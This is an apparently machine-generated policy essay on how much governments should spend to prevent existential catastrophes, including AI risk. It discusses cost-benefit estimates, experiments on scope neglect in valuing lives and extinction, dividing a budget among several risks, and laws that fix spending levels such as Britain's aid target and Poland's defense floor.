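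The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones measures income over ten-year periods when he calculates what the spending achieves, but he values a life in single years of consumption. This makes the benefits look ten times as large relative to the costs. If both are in ten-year periods, the best budget in the main example is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Counting one future generation raises the best budget to roughly 2.7% of GDP. With a 5% extinction risk, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it would be about 8% even counting only people alive today. These corrected figures don't appear in the draft, and its simulations have the same problem.

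A simpler argument in the paper avoids the mismatch. At $10 million per life, eliminating a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. This is the most that would be worth spending to eliminate the entire risk. If the money removed only a tenth of the risk, the maximum would be about 0.6% of GDP, or roughly $180 billion a year.

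Jones also compares AI with COVID-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, while many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. He admits that the pandemic was relatively short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The comparison suggests that people will bear large costs once a danger has arrived, whereas under the Act they would have to pay beforehand.

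Jones's published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still concludes in its abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers, but he told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the right number. One percent of GDP would be about $300 billion a year, more than four times the Act's minimum, and all of it would go to reducing AI risk.

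### What governments spend now

No agency appears to publish a total for spending on existential risk, and the available estimates are old. Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019 and say that funding to prevent future pandemics hasn't increased much since. They estimate that spending on catastrophic risks from AI is below $100 million a year. Both figures depend on which spending is counted. For example, much of the biosecurity money is poorly suited to the most extreme threats.

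The AI estimate is probably out of date, because governments have since set up offices such as CAISI. Even so, it is tiny compared with what the US government wants to spend on AI itself. The 2027 defense request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

The table compares the main budgets with projected federal spending for 2026 and military spending in the year to June 2026. The GDP figures again assume a $30 trillion economy.

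| Budget | Per year | Share of federal spending | Compared with military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity in 2019 | $3 billion | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Shulman and Thornley's programs | $40 billion | 0.5% | 4% |
| Catastrophe Prevention Act | $70 billion | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1% of GDP | $300 billion | 4% | 33% |
| Ceiling for a one-in-a-thousand reduction | $442 billion | 6% | 49% |
| Jones's main example, as published in the draft | $4.7 trillion | 64% | 527% |

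If current spending is close to the old estimates, the Act would raise it many times over, so the average benefit of present programs is a poor guide to the benefit of the added money. The first $3 billion may have gone to the best laboratories and the most obvious precautions, and agencies might struggle to find good uses for another $67 billion right away. A law could deal with this by raising the minimum gradually over several years.

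### A third of AI research, or as much as the military

Some proposals set a share of the budget without calculating the benefits. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

A one-third share is easy to remember, and it makes safety spending grow as AI companies grow. But it is a share of AI research spending, not of public spending, so companies would pay much of the cost. A company with a $9 billion research budget would owe $3 billion. If it cut the budget to $6 billion, it would owe only $2 billion, even if its existing systems were as dangerous as before. Companies could also count work they would have done anyway, such as making a chatbot more polite, as safety or ethics research.

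The fraction also does not come from an estimate of how much risk the money would remove. It seems to be a judgment that safety deserves attention on a similar scale to making AI more capable. People could agree with that judgment but disagree about whether the right fraction is a third, a tenth or a half.

Other advocates argue that if AI is as dangerous as foreign armies, countries should spend about as much on AI safety as on their militaries. In the United States, that would be about $900 billion a year.

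The size of a danger doesn't show how much another dollar would reduce it. Suppose danger A has a 5% chance of killing everyone and danger B has a 1% chance. Researchers have already tried every good idea for reducing A, so another $10 billion would do nothing there, but it would cut B's risk in half. A government that divided its money in proportion to the size of the dangers would give A five times as much as B, even though all the extra money should go to B.

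Additional spending on AI safety could help a lot at first and help less as the budget grows. Doubling a $100 million budget could pay for hundreds more researchers. Increasing a $500 billion budget to $900 billion probably wouldn't help nearly as much, because there aren't enough qualified people to hire and some of the most useful measures, such as limits on dangerous training runs, cost the government little. Diminishing returns can therefore support a large increase when the starting budget is very low.

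The military budget isn't a reliable standard either. Besides preventing national destruction, militaries protect shipping, support allies and fight smaller wars. A country may also spend too much or too little on its military. The Maryland participants thought $60 billion of the core defense budget was unnecessary. If they were right, an existential risk budget set to match defense spending would include the same excess.

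The comparison is more useful for judging whether the country could afford $70 billion. If Congress can consider a defense request about $600 billion above recent military spending, it is hard to argue that the country can't find $70 billion. The comparison doesn't show that the $70 billion would be well spent, and the defense request covers authority to spend money over several years.

### Whose probabilities and values?

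Cost-benefit estimates depend on someone's choice of probabilities, so they are less neutral than they seem. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the study of existential risk relies too heavily on the beliefs of a small, powerful and unrepresentative group. They consider this undemocratic, because the risks affect everyone.

The objection clearly applies to Shulman and Thornley's probabilities. All three numbers in their main calculation come from Ord, and many of the estimates they cite in support come from forecasters, AI researchers and people who attended a conference on global catastrophes. People who already think extinction is likely are more inclined to spend their careers studying it, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks, even though they may know more about the subject than other people.

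The values are less vulnerable, because the value of a statistical life comes largely from ordinary workers' choices about pay and danger. The method could still favor rich people, who can pay more to avoid the same risk, so agencies use an average to avoid giving their lives more weight. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation also counts only American lives, though they argue that saving people abroad would be a further reason to fund the programs.

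In response to doubts about their probabilities, Shulman and Thornley argue that the estimates needn't be accurate, because the programs would be worthwhile even if the risk were much lower. Before discounting, the Act must lower each American's chance of dying in a catastrophe over ten years by about 0.016 percentage points to be worth its cost. If that chance is 1%, as they estimate, the Act must remove 1.6% of the risk. If they have overestimated the risk tenfold, it must remove 16%, which is a lot to expect from a single country's budget.

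Using the public's risk estimates instead of the experts' wouldn't necessarily make the budget smaller. In the 2018 survey, the median participant thought humanity had a 5% chance of going extinct within 100 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per decade, and the Act would have to remove about 3% of that risk. But such answers are too unstable for Congress to base an exact sum on them.

Cremer and Kemp's objection applies more strongly to the choice of which dangers to count. British adults named climate change as a cause of extinction far more often than they named AI, but neither Shulman and Thornley's calculation nor the Act includes climate change. Even a correct calculation can't make up for leaving out a danger that voters care about. Congress could let a randomly selected panel of citizens help choose the list of dangers and ask the Government Accountability Office to publish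 how much each program would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. Members could then debate whether a 1-in-6,300 reduction is believable without having to agree on how likely the world is to end.

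## Experiments on scope neglect in judging catastrophe

Cost-benefit analysts value a program in proportion to the deaths it would prevent, but people answering surveys often don't. In the best-known experiment, respondents offered nearly the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Voters who think about human deaths in the same way could support the Catastrophe Prevention Act and still choose a budget that depends little on how many people a catastrophe could kill.

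Most experiments on scope neglect are about lakes, birds and forests. A few researchers have asked about human extinction, but they mainly asked how bad it would be or how to split a fixed sum, not how large a budget should be.

### The bird study

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the government to seek compensation for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see, and to estimate that harm through contingent valuation. In this method, researchers describe a benefit and ask people the most they would pay for it. Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to test whether the method works.

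For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues gave questionnaires to shoppers at two malls. The shoppers read that migratory birds were dying in ponds of waste oil, that a proposed federal rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, and that oil companies would pass on the cost through higher prices. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. The team randomly handed out three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in the number of birds.

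| Birds saved per year | Share of the region's 8.5 million birds, as described to respondents | Average answer | Median answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 | 281 |

A hundredfold increase in birds raised the average answer by 10% and left the median unchanged. Respondents offered about 4 cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. Individual answers varied so much that the true difference between the two groups' averages could be from about −$21 to $37, but even $37 would be an increase of less than 50%. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the method to pass this test easily.

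The answers aren't necessarily irrational. Someone who cares mainly about whether ducks survive as a population may think that losing 2% of them a year is about as harmless as losing almost none. This reasoning doesn't apply to human catastrophes, because a disaster that killed 8 million people would leave about 99.9% of humanity alive, while extinction would kill everyone.

### Why people might ignore the number

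One explanation is that people respond to a mental image of a single victim. A shopper reads about the ponds, pictures one duck struggling in the oil, feels sorry for it and bases her dollar amount on that feeling. She would picture the same duck whether she read about 2,000 birds or 200,000.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, similarly argue that the dollar amounts survey respondents give for public issues, and those jurors set as punitive damages, express attitudes more than economic preferences. This would also explain why the amounts vary so much. Two equally upset people might write $10 and $500 because there is no standard way to turn being upset into money.

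Another explanation, which the psychologist Paul Slovic has done much to develop, is that people become numb to large numbers. The first death feels enormous, while a million more deaths on top of 800 million feel like nothing. If numbing is the main cause, budgets should still rise with the death toll, but more and more slowly, whereas they shouldn't rise at all if people respond only to the image of one victim.

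People may also use money to express approval. Kahneman and Knetsch argued that respondents are paying for the "moral satisfaction" of contributing to a good cause. A person who drops a dollar into a collection tin doesn't usually ask how many people the charity helps, and might give the same dollar to a charity ten times as large. In the 2023 pandemic survey, the median American offered $25 a year for a system to stop outbreaks, the same amount the median shopper had offered for the birds three decades earlier. The match is partly a coincidence, because $25 was worth more then and people like round numbers, but it is what we would expect if many people have a usual amount they give to good causes.

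The explanations overlap, since someone who pictures the duck may also want to feel generous. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *scope insensitivity* points out that experiments to separate the two are hard to design. The distinction still matters for the Act because, if voters mainly want to express approval, voting for any extinction-prevention law might satisfy them, and they might not mind much if Congress cut the minimum from $70 billion to $7 billion.

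### Do better surveys remove the effect?

The economist Richard Carson thinks scope neglect mostly comes from bad surveys. His *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of something, such as wetlands, drinking water risks or car deaths prevented, and gave significantly different answers. He argues that most of the studies that found scope neglect used small samples, confusing descriptions, or settings such as shopping malls, where people give surveys little attention.

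Some of his examples suggest that respondents notice details when a survey is clear. In a study of California's Mono Lake, people valued two successive rises in the water level highly but put a much lower value on a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers. In another study, a pilot survey about toxic chemicals in fish found no difference between a partial and a complete information program, but a difference appeared after the researcher made the questionnaire easier to understand.

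Carson also reanalyzed a small repeat of the bird study in which 87 people thought aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122, in order of the number of birds. When he removed the two largest answers, the averages became $54, $62 and $88, which rise with the number of birds as expected. But the equation he fitted to all the answers implies that people would pay only about twice as much for 200,000 birds as for 2,000. He also found a significant trend in the original bird study after trimming extreme answers, but he conceded that this study should probably count as evidence of scope neglect.

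Critics replied that a significant difference can still be far too small. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, argued that the usual test shows only whether answers change, not whether they change by an appropriate amount. They found that the vast majority of studies don't provide enough information to judge this. They also said that the effect in a study by Chapman and colleagues was significant but too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, responded that the critics had misinterpreted their study.

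Researchers disagree about how much answers should change. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, treats this as a question of economic as well as statistical significance, and discusses an "adding-up test" that Desvousges, Mathews and Train promote. Under this test, if people would pay $30 to clean one lake and, once it is clean, $20 more to clean another, a separate group should offer about $50 to clean both. The second lake can be worth less than the first, so the test doesn't require people to pay twice as much for twice the benefit. But Carson argues that earlier tests of this kind relied on strong assumptions that often don't hold.

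Both sides had a stake in the answer. Exxon paid for the bird study, although Kevin Boyle, one of the study's economists, says the company didn't influence how the team conducted it. Carson helped develop the method and led a large survey that used it to value the harm from the same spill. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports the results.

Carson's evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that people always ignore quantity, but the critics' point matters more for a catastrophe budget. If voters offered $25 to prevent 8 million deaths and $30 to prevent 8 billion, a large enough survey would find a statistically significant scope effect, yet Congress would learn almost nothing about how much larger the second budget should be.

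Some apparent scope neglect is really doubt that a program will work. Carson describes a survey in which people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all. A voter could likewise offer less to prevent extinction than to prevent an ordinary epidemic because she doubts the government can prevent extinction.

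Answers also depend on whether people can compare quantities. Carson reports that when the same person values several quantities, the answers almost always differ. Kahneman objected that such comparisons can hide scope neglect, and the usual argument is that respondents then try to look consistent. In his 2010 foreword to the bird study, Boyle argues instead that shoppers normally see the alternatives before they choose, so asking about only one quantity is unusually demanding. A ballot measure is similar to asking about one quantity, because voters see a single proposal. Members of Congress who decide between a $7 billion fund and a $70 billion fund can compare them directly, and may show less scope neglect.

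### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

A death toll does not include the end of humanity's future, which longtermists consider by far the greater loss. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, the psychologists who wrote the Future of Life Institute article on how unstable people's views of extinction are, used studies of about 2,500 people to test whether the public agrees.

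In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% said extinction would be bad. Respondents also rated how important it was to fund work to reduce the risk of extinction compared with other areas of government, such as education, health care and social security. The average rating was 5.4 on a scale from 1 (much less important) to 7 (much more important).

This is more favorable to the Act than the priority polls, because respondents had to compare extinction prevention with popular programs. It is hard to reconcile with Friedman's larger survey, in which nuclear war ranked only 21st for spending. The small sample and the focus on extinction may have raised the rating. Respondents also didn't have to say how much money they would move, and someone could consider extinction prevention more important than schools and still think it needs only a small fraction of their budget.

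For the main studies, Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes:

- A: There is no catastrophe.
- B: A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Most participants ranked A best and C worst. Parfit asked whether the difference in badness is greater between A and B or between B and C. People who choose the difference between B and C think extinction is uniquely bad, far worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors who could rebuild. Parfit held this view but predicted that most people would not.

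Separate groups answered different versions of the question. For one group, the victims were zebras. For another, the catastrophe left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third group was reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from B but not from C. The last group read that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows what share of those who ranked A best and C worst in each group found extinction uniquely bad.

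| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very long and good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit expected, most British and American adults did not find extinction uniquely bad when they read the plain question. Only about a fifth did, compared with about seven in ten when they read about a long and wonderful future. Results for the other versions fell in between, although the American result for sterilization could easily be due to chance.

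Schubert and colleagues think people normally focus on the victims' suffering. The zebra version supports this explanation, because people seem to feel less for each zebra and can think more about the species. The sterilization version also takes attention away from death, and it had a clear effect in Britain.

The last column covers only 65 people, whom the researchers chose because they named existential risk as their most important cause, so their answers don't show what experts in general think. But they suggest a likely source of disagreement over the Act. The people most eager to write its list of programs might give far more weight to a 1% chance of extinction than to a 1% chance of losing four-fifths of humanity, while most voters would give the two fairly similar weight.

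### Scope neglect or a different moral view?

Most people's answers to Parfit's question are not scope neglect of the kind found in the bird study. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the catastrophe in B would kill 6.6 billion (80% of humanity), and C would kill another 1.7 billion (20%). Someone who counted every death equally, and nothing else, would say that the difference between A and B is four times as great as the difference between B and C. Someone who ignored numbers completely would also say that the difference between A and B is greater, because B and C would seem about equally bad, so we can't tell from this answer whether a person is counting deaths or ignoring numbers.

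People could still be neglecting the number of future lives. If they had simply forgotten about the future, a reminder should change their answers, and among British adults it raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50%. The description of a wonderful future raised it to 77%. Different people read each version, but the figures suggest a rough breakdown of 100 British adults:

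- 23 find extinction uniquely bad without help.
- 27 more do so after a reminder about the future.
- 27 more do so only if the future would be extraordinarily good.
- 23 don't, even then.

Neglect plausibly explains only the answers of people whom the reminder would change, and some of them may have taken it as a hint about the right answer. The next group may have reasonably doubted the facts. In the preliminary survey, Americans expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse. The description also said that humanity would return to its original size after B. Anyone who doubted this when reading the plain question would have seen B as a much greater loss.

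Those who still disagreed may hold a different moral view. Many people, including some philosophers, don't think the world is worse because a happy person never comes into existence. Someone with this view can deny that extinction is uniquely bad without neglecting scope. When participants in the preliminary survey were asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, their average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint.

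People who were better at resisting obvious but wrong answers on a short test of reflection were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to this view. That is possible, but the test measures reasoning about puzzles with correct answers, and the value of future people isn't that kind of puzzle.

This disagreement may make little practical difference to the Act. Suppose one program would reduce the chance of B by a tenth of a percentage point, and another would do the same for C. A voter who counts only deaths should pay up to 1.25 times as much for the second program, while a longtermist might pay thousands of times as much. But the voter who counts only deaths would still have good reason to fund both programs generously, and Shulman and Thornley's calculation supports such funding without relying on future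 generations. This voter would probably prefer a law that covers global catastrophic risk to one that covers only extinction.

### Dividing a budget among several risks

People can also misjudge how risks combine. If humanity faces several independent extinction risks, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths show in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* that a small improvement can therefore be worth more than a large one.

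In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Its chance of surviving both is 4% × 40%, or 1.6%. A government can afford only one of two programs:

- Raise the first chance from 4% to 9%: 9% × 40% = 3.6%.
- Raise the second chance from 40% to 80%: 4% × 80% = 3.2%.

The 5-point improvement beats the 40-point improvement because it multiplies the overall chance of survival by 2.25, while the other program only doubles it.

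The researchers also worked out how to divide a budget when each dollar spent on a given risk buys the same improvement in the chance of surviving it. Each risk's ratio is the current chance of survival divided by the improvement that the whole budget would buy. The money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. That ratio rises as the survival chance improves, and when it reaches the next lowest ratio, the two risks should share the money.

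Suppose the budget is $100 million, and spending all of it would raise the chance of surviving risk A from 20% to 60%, or of surviving risk B from 30% to 60%. The ratio is 0.5 for A (20 divided by 40) and 1 for B (30 divided by 30). The first $50 million should go to A, which raises its survival chance to 40% and its ratio to 1. The remaining $50 million should then be divided equally between A and B. With $75 million for A and $25 million for B, the overall chance of survival is 50% × 37.5%, or 18.75%. Splitting the whole budget evenly would give 18%, as would spending it all on A.

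In the first experiment, 783 Americans each divided a hypothetical $100 million among three risks six times, with different numbers each time. On average they split the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 when all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 when each risk gets a third. The average was 1.03 for participants, as in a split of 50%, 30% and 20%, and 0.83 for the best allocations, as in a split of 64%, 29% and 7%. The researchers seem to have used average allocations for each task, which could exaggerate how evenly individuals split the money. If half the participants gave everything to A and half to B, the average would be an even split that nobody chose.

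Participants correctly gave more money to risks that responded well to spending, but they paid too little attention to the current chance of survival. In a simple model of their choices, responsiveness to spending had about four-fifths of the weight it had in the best allocations, while the current chance of survival had only about a quarter.

Another 1,289 people saw the same choices in different words, and their allocations were no better. One version emphasized the chance of avoiding each disaster. The other also stated how many times higher that chance would be if the whole budget went to one risk, which is almost exactly what people needed to know. Of the people who took this second version, 59% failed a check of attention and understanding, compared with about a third in the other versions.

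Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should compare whole packages instead of separate programs. They would see how much money each package gives to each risk and how much it would reduce the chance of any catastrophe. For example, an adviser might tell Congress that one way of dividing the Act's $70 billion would lower the ten-year risk from 1.85% to 1.75%, and another would lower it to 1.65%. Members could then choose the second without multiplying anything. The researchers haven't tested this remedy, and its usefulness would depend on the accuracy of the estimates.

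The multiplication problem also matters much less when the risks are small. One task involved disasters with chances of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave humanity less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. In an online discussion, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates of a 10% risk from AI and a 3% risk from engineered pandemics. At those levels, removing a percentage point of AI risk is worth only about 8% more than removing a point of pandemic risk.

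The habit of splitting money evenly could still cause trouble for the Act. An even division among its three threats would give AI safety about $23 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's list of programs includes at most $1 billion a year for it. Some spreading makes sense in practice because returns diminish, which the experiment left out for simplicity. But the law shouldn't guarantee each threat an equal share just because equal shares look fair.

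### An experiment on the Act's budget

No experiment seems to have tested whether the death toll changes how much people would require the government to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning about 3,000 people to read about a disaster that kills 8 million people, 800 million people, or everyone (roughly 8 billion people). The last version has to use the word "everyone" because exactly 8 billion deaths would leave some 300 million survivors.

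Everything else would stay the same. Each group would read that the disaster has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years, and that a government program would reduce this to 0.9%. Participants would say whether Congress should require that a minimum share of federal spending go to the program each year, then write the share in an empty box. Afterward, they would say how likely they really think the disaster is and how much they think the program would reduce the risk.

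Cost-benefit analysis gives a rough standard for judging the answers. The table is based on the assumptions that Americans die in proportion to their share of the world's population, that a statistical life is worth $13 million and that the federal budget is $7 trillion.

| Worldwide deaths | American deaths | Most the program is worth per year | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 340,000 | $440 million | 0.006% |
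| 800 million | 34 million | $44 billion | 0.6% |
| Everyone | 340 million | $442 billion | 6% |

Nobody should expect ordinary people to reproduce these figures. A sensible person might want less than a tenfold increase because taxes become more painful as they rise, or more than 0.006% for the smallest disaster because she also cares about foreigners. But the researchers should decide before the survey how large an increase counts as adequate. Otherwise they could end up in the same argument as Carson and his critics.

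Scope neglect would be the likely explanation if the median share were about 1% in all three groups, even among people who accepted the 1% risk and thought the program would work. Numbing would produce slightly rising medians, perhaps 1%, 1.3% and 1.6%. If the share rose about tenfold between 800 million deaths and extinction, people would seem to be counting deaths. A much larger increase would suggest that they also valued humanity's future.

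Budgets might also stay flat because participants don't believe the stated risk. They might accept that a disaster could kill 8 million people but think the chance of extinction is one in a million. The higher stakes and the lower probability could then cancel out. To check this, the researchers could tell some participants that the risk is 5% instead of 1%. If budgets hardly changed, participants might be relying on their own estimates, or they might be ignoring probabilities as well as death tolls. Their answers about how likely the disaster is would help distinguish between these explanations.

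If doubt that spending works lowers budgets, people who thought the disaster likely but the program useless would set low budgets. As with probability, the researchers should vary the program's stated effect and not rely only on what people say afterward, because someone who dislikes taxes may write a low figure first and then justify it by saying that the program would fail.

Anchoring can look like scope neglect, because any number on the screen can pull all three groups toward the same answer. To distinguish the two, the researchers could tell some people in each group that a similar program gets 0.1% of the budget, tell others that one gets 5%, and give the rest no figure. Anchoring would be the more likely cause if the three groups gave similar answers only when they saw a figure, and scope neglect would be more likely if their answers were also similar without one.

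At the end, participants could see all three disasters and revise their answers. Large revisions would suggest that people care about the death toll but need to compare disasters to take it into account. Knowing this would help anyone deciding how to describe the Act on a ballot.

### High support with flat budgets

Scope neglect could keep preferred budgets from rising with the death toll without lowering support for a mandate, because a yes-or-no question only measures whether people think something is worth doing. A disaster that kills 8 million people is already terrible. If 70% of voters think preventing it deserves a guaranteed budget, and voters ignore the death toll, 70% will say the same about extinction. A pollster would find a solid majority for the law in every group and see no sign of scope neglect.

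The problem appears when the question includes a price. Suppose the median voter, like Ruth, would spend up to $2 billion a year to prevent any disaster, however large. A law with a $1 billion minimum could pass easily for all three death tolls, but one with a $70 billion minimum would fail for all three, even though by the standard above $70 billion is far too much for preventing the smallest disaster and a bargain for preventing extinction.

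Voters who paid attention to scale might reject spending $70 billion to reduce the risk of the smallest disaster but accept it to reduce the risk of extinction by the same amount. Scope neglect can therefore reduce support for a large budget on a yes-or-no question. It can also raise support for spending too much on small disasters, since a voter with a fixed $2 billion in mind would give that amount to a program worth only $440 million.

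A sponsor who wanted the Act to pass might ask voters to approve the principle of a legal minimum and leave the amount to Congress. Scope neglect would then do little to distort the vote. But legislators may be no better at judging scale than their constituents, and Elga and colleagues think their experiment should be repeated with policymakers before researchers draw strong conclusions about how societies should decide.

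## Laws that already fix a level of spending

The Catastrophe Prevention Act is hypothetical, but legislatures have passed several similar laws. Britain fixed foreign aid as a share of national income, and Poland did the same for defense. The United States gave disease prevention an automatic yearly sum, and it ordered NASA to find dangerous asteroids without promising any money for the search. Legislative votes don't directly measure public opinion, and none of these laws covers existential risk in general. But unlike surveys, they show how well a legal minimum protects spending once a government would rather use the money for something else.

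### Britain's 0.7% for foreign aid

The aid target is much older than the British law. In the 1960s, economists estimated how much outside money poor countries needed in order to grow, and in 1970 the UN General Assembly recommended that rich countries give 0.7% of their national income in official aid. This history comes from *Management of the official development assistance spending target*, a 2025 note by the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, the official watchdog for British aid. Britain first reached 0.7% in 2013 and put the target into law in 2015.

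The UK's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* requires the Secretary of State to ensure that aid reaches 0.7% of gross national income (GNI, a measure close to GDP) every calendar year. If aid falls short, the minister must tell Parliament why and describe any steps toward meeting the target the following year. The explanation can refer to the economy, the effect on taxes and borrowing, or events abroad. Section 3 makes this explanation the only way to hold the government to account, and a breach doesn't make anything the government does unlawful.

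Fox (2025), in *Breaching the 0.7% international aid target*, describes how little attention members of Parliament paid to these provisions. A committee had warned in 2010 that a nearly identical draft would give governments "an easy excuse for not meeting the target." The House of Commons spent five minutes on the accountability clauses when it examined the final bill in committee. Lord Forsyth told the House of Lords that the bill imposed a duty only to report a failure, not to spend the money.

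In November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government announced that it would cut aid to 0.5% the next year. Ministers first said they would probably need to change the law, then decided they could miss the target without doing so. In July 2021 the Chancellor said aid would return to 0.7% only once the government was not borrowing for day-to-day spending and underlying debt was falling. The Commons approved these conditions by 333 votes to 298 in a motion with no legal force. A charity that had lost funding asked the High Court to review the cut. According to ICAI, the court refused because it considered the government to be acting within the 2015 law.

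The cuts deepened after the emergency ended. In February 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that aid would fall to 0.3% of GNI by 2027 to pay for an increase in defense spending to 2.5% of GDP. The Treasury estimated that this would save £6.5 billion a year compared with keeping aid at 0.5%, the same amount as the planned increase for defense. A minister called 0.3% the "new normal." The campaign group ONE threatened to sue, arguing that the government had replaced the target instead of missing it temporarily. The 0.7% duty is still in force, and ministers continue to make the required statement. The July 2025 statement, the UK Parliament's *0.7 per cent of GNI on ODA target 2024* (2025), cites forecasts that the government won't meet the two conditions before the next election.

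UK aid was £13.04 billion in 2025, or 0.43% of GNI, according to *A day of statistics painting a bleak picture for the world's poorest* (2026) by Bond, a network of British aid charities. Meeting the legal target would have taken about £8 billion more. By 2027–28, aid is expected to be 42% below its 2023 peak, according to ICAI's *UK aid spending to 2029* (2026).

Britain met the target in each of the law's first six years, from 2015 to 2020, and has missed it every year since. It had also met the target in 2013 and 2014, before the law existed, so agreement among the main parties may have mattered more than the law.

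Voters gave ministers little reason to fear breaking the law, since about two-thirds of Britons supported the 2020 cut when YouGov asked about it. *Security threats and military spending* (Addario, 2025) reports that in 2024 40% of Britons wanted more military spending and 20% wanted less, although the survey didn't ask whether the money should come from aid. Aid mostly benefits foreigners, whereas an existential-risk budget would also protect the voters who pay for it, so they might defend it more strongly. But they would never see the catastrophe it prevented, so they might not miss the program either.

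### Poland's defense floor and NATO's targets

Poland's Homeland Defence Act became law in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to *Finansowanie celów militarnych w Polsce*, a Polish study of military finance, Article 40 requires the state to budget at least 2.2% of GDP for defense in 2022 and at least 3% after that. The government had planned to reach only 2.5% by 2024, according to its own *More troops and more money for defence*. The news site Notes from Poland reported that nobody in the lower house voted against the law and that the opposition-controlled Senate approved it unanimously.

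Poland already had a minimum of this kind under an earlier law. From 2004 it was 1.95% of the previous year's GDP, and the Polish government's text of that law gives 2% for 2018 and 2019. Supervision relied on the cabinet's reports to parliament every two years on the progress of military modernization. The verb in both laws means to assign money to a purpose, so a government could arguably comply by budgeting 3% even if the army failed to spend it all.

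Polish military spending has risen far above the floor, from 1.8% of GDP in 2013 to 4.2% in 2024, by Addario's figures. Some of the money comes from a separate Armed Forces Support Fund, which can issue bonds, so the total isn't directly comparable with the 3% that must come from the state budget. Shephard Media, a defense publisher, reported that the defense minister credited the law when the cabinet proposed a record budget for 2023 of more than 94 billion zlotys (about $20 billion).

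The minister probably overstated the law's effect. Over the same eleven years, military spending rose from 1% to 3.3% of GDP in Latvia, from 0.8% to 3.1% in Lithuania, and from 1.9% to 3.4% in Estonia. Fear of Russia can explain the increases in all four countries, including the three where Poland's law didn't apply. The law might still have helped the Polish army sign long contracts, because suppliers could expect the money to continue.

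Polish support for the 3% could fall if the danger seemed to pass, as British opinion suggests. Addario reports Britons' answers to the same question over almost four decades. In 1990, as the Cold War was ending, only 8% wanted more military spending and 48% wanted less. If Polish opinion ever moved that far, a later parliament could lower the 3% by an ordinary vote. The Catastrophe Prevention Act would be just as easy to weaken once voters stopped worrying.

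NATO has pursued the same aim without legislation. In 2014 its members made a political promise, which no court could enforce, to move toward spending 2% of GDP on defense within ten years. Three members met the guideline in 2014, and NATO expected all members with armed forces to meet it in 2025. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, members agreed to spend 5% by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defense and up to 1.5% for related needs such as infrastructure, civil preparedness and cybersecurity. Spain said it could meet its military obligations with much less.

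NATO's 2% target had less legal force than Britain's aid law, but compliance with it was eventually better, probably mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Members also had a reason to comply because President Trump had suggested that the United States might not defend allies that spent too little on defence. A government that neglects extinction prevention faces no comparable threat from another country, since every country benefits from a safer world whether or not it pays. A purely political target for existential-risk spending might therefore work less well than NATO's.

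### The US Prevention and Public Health Fund

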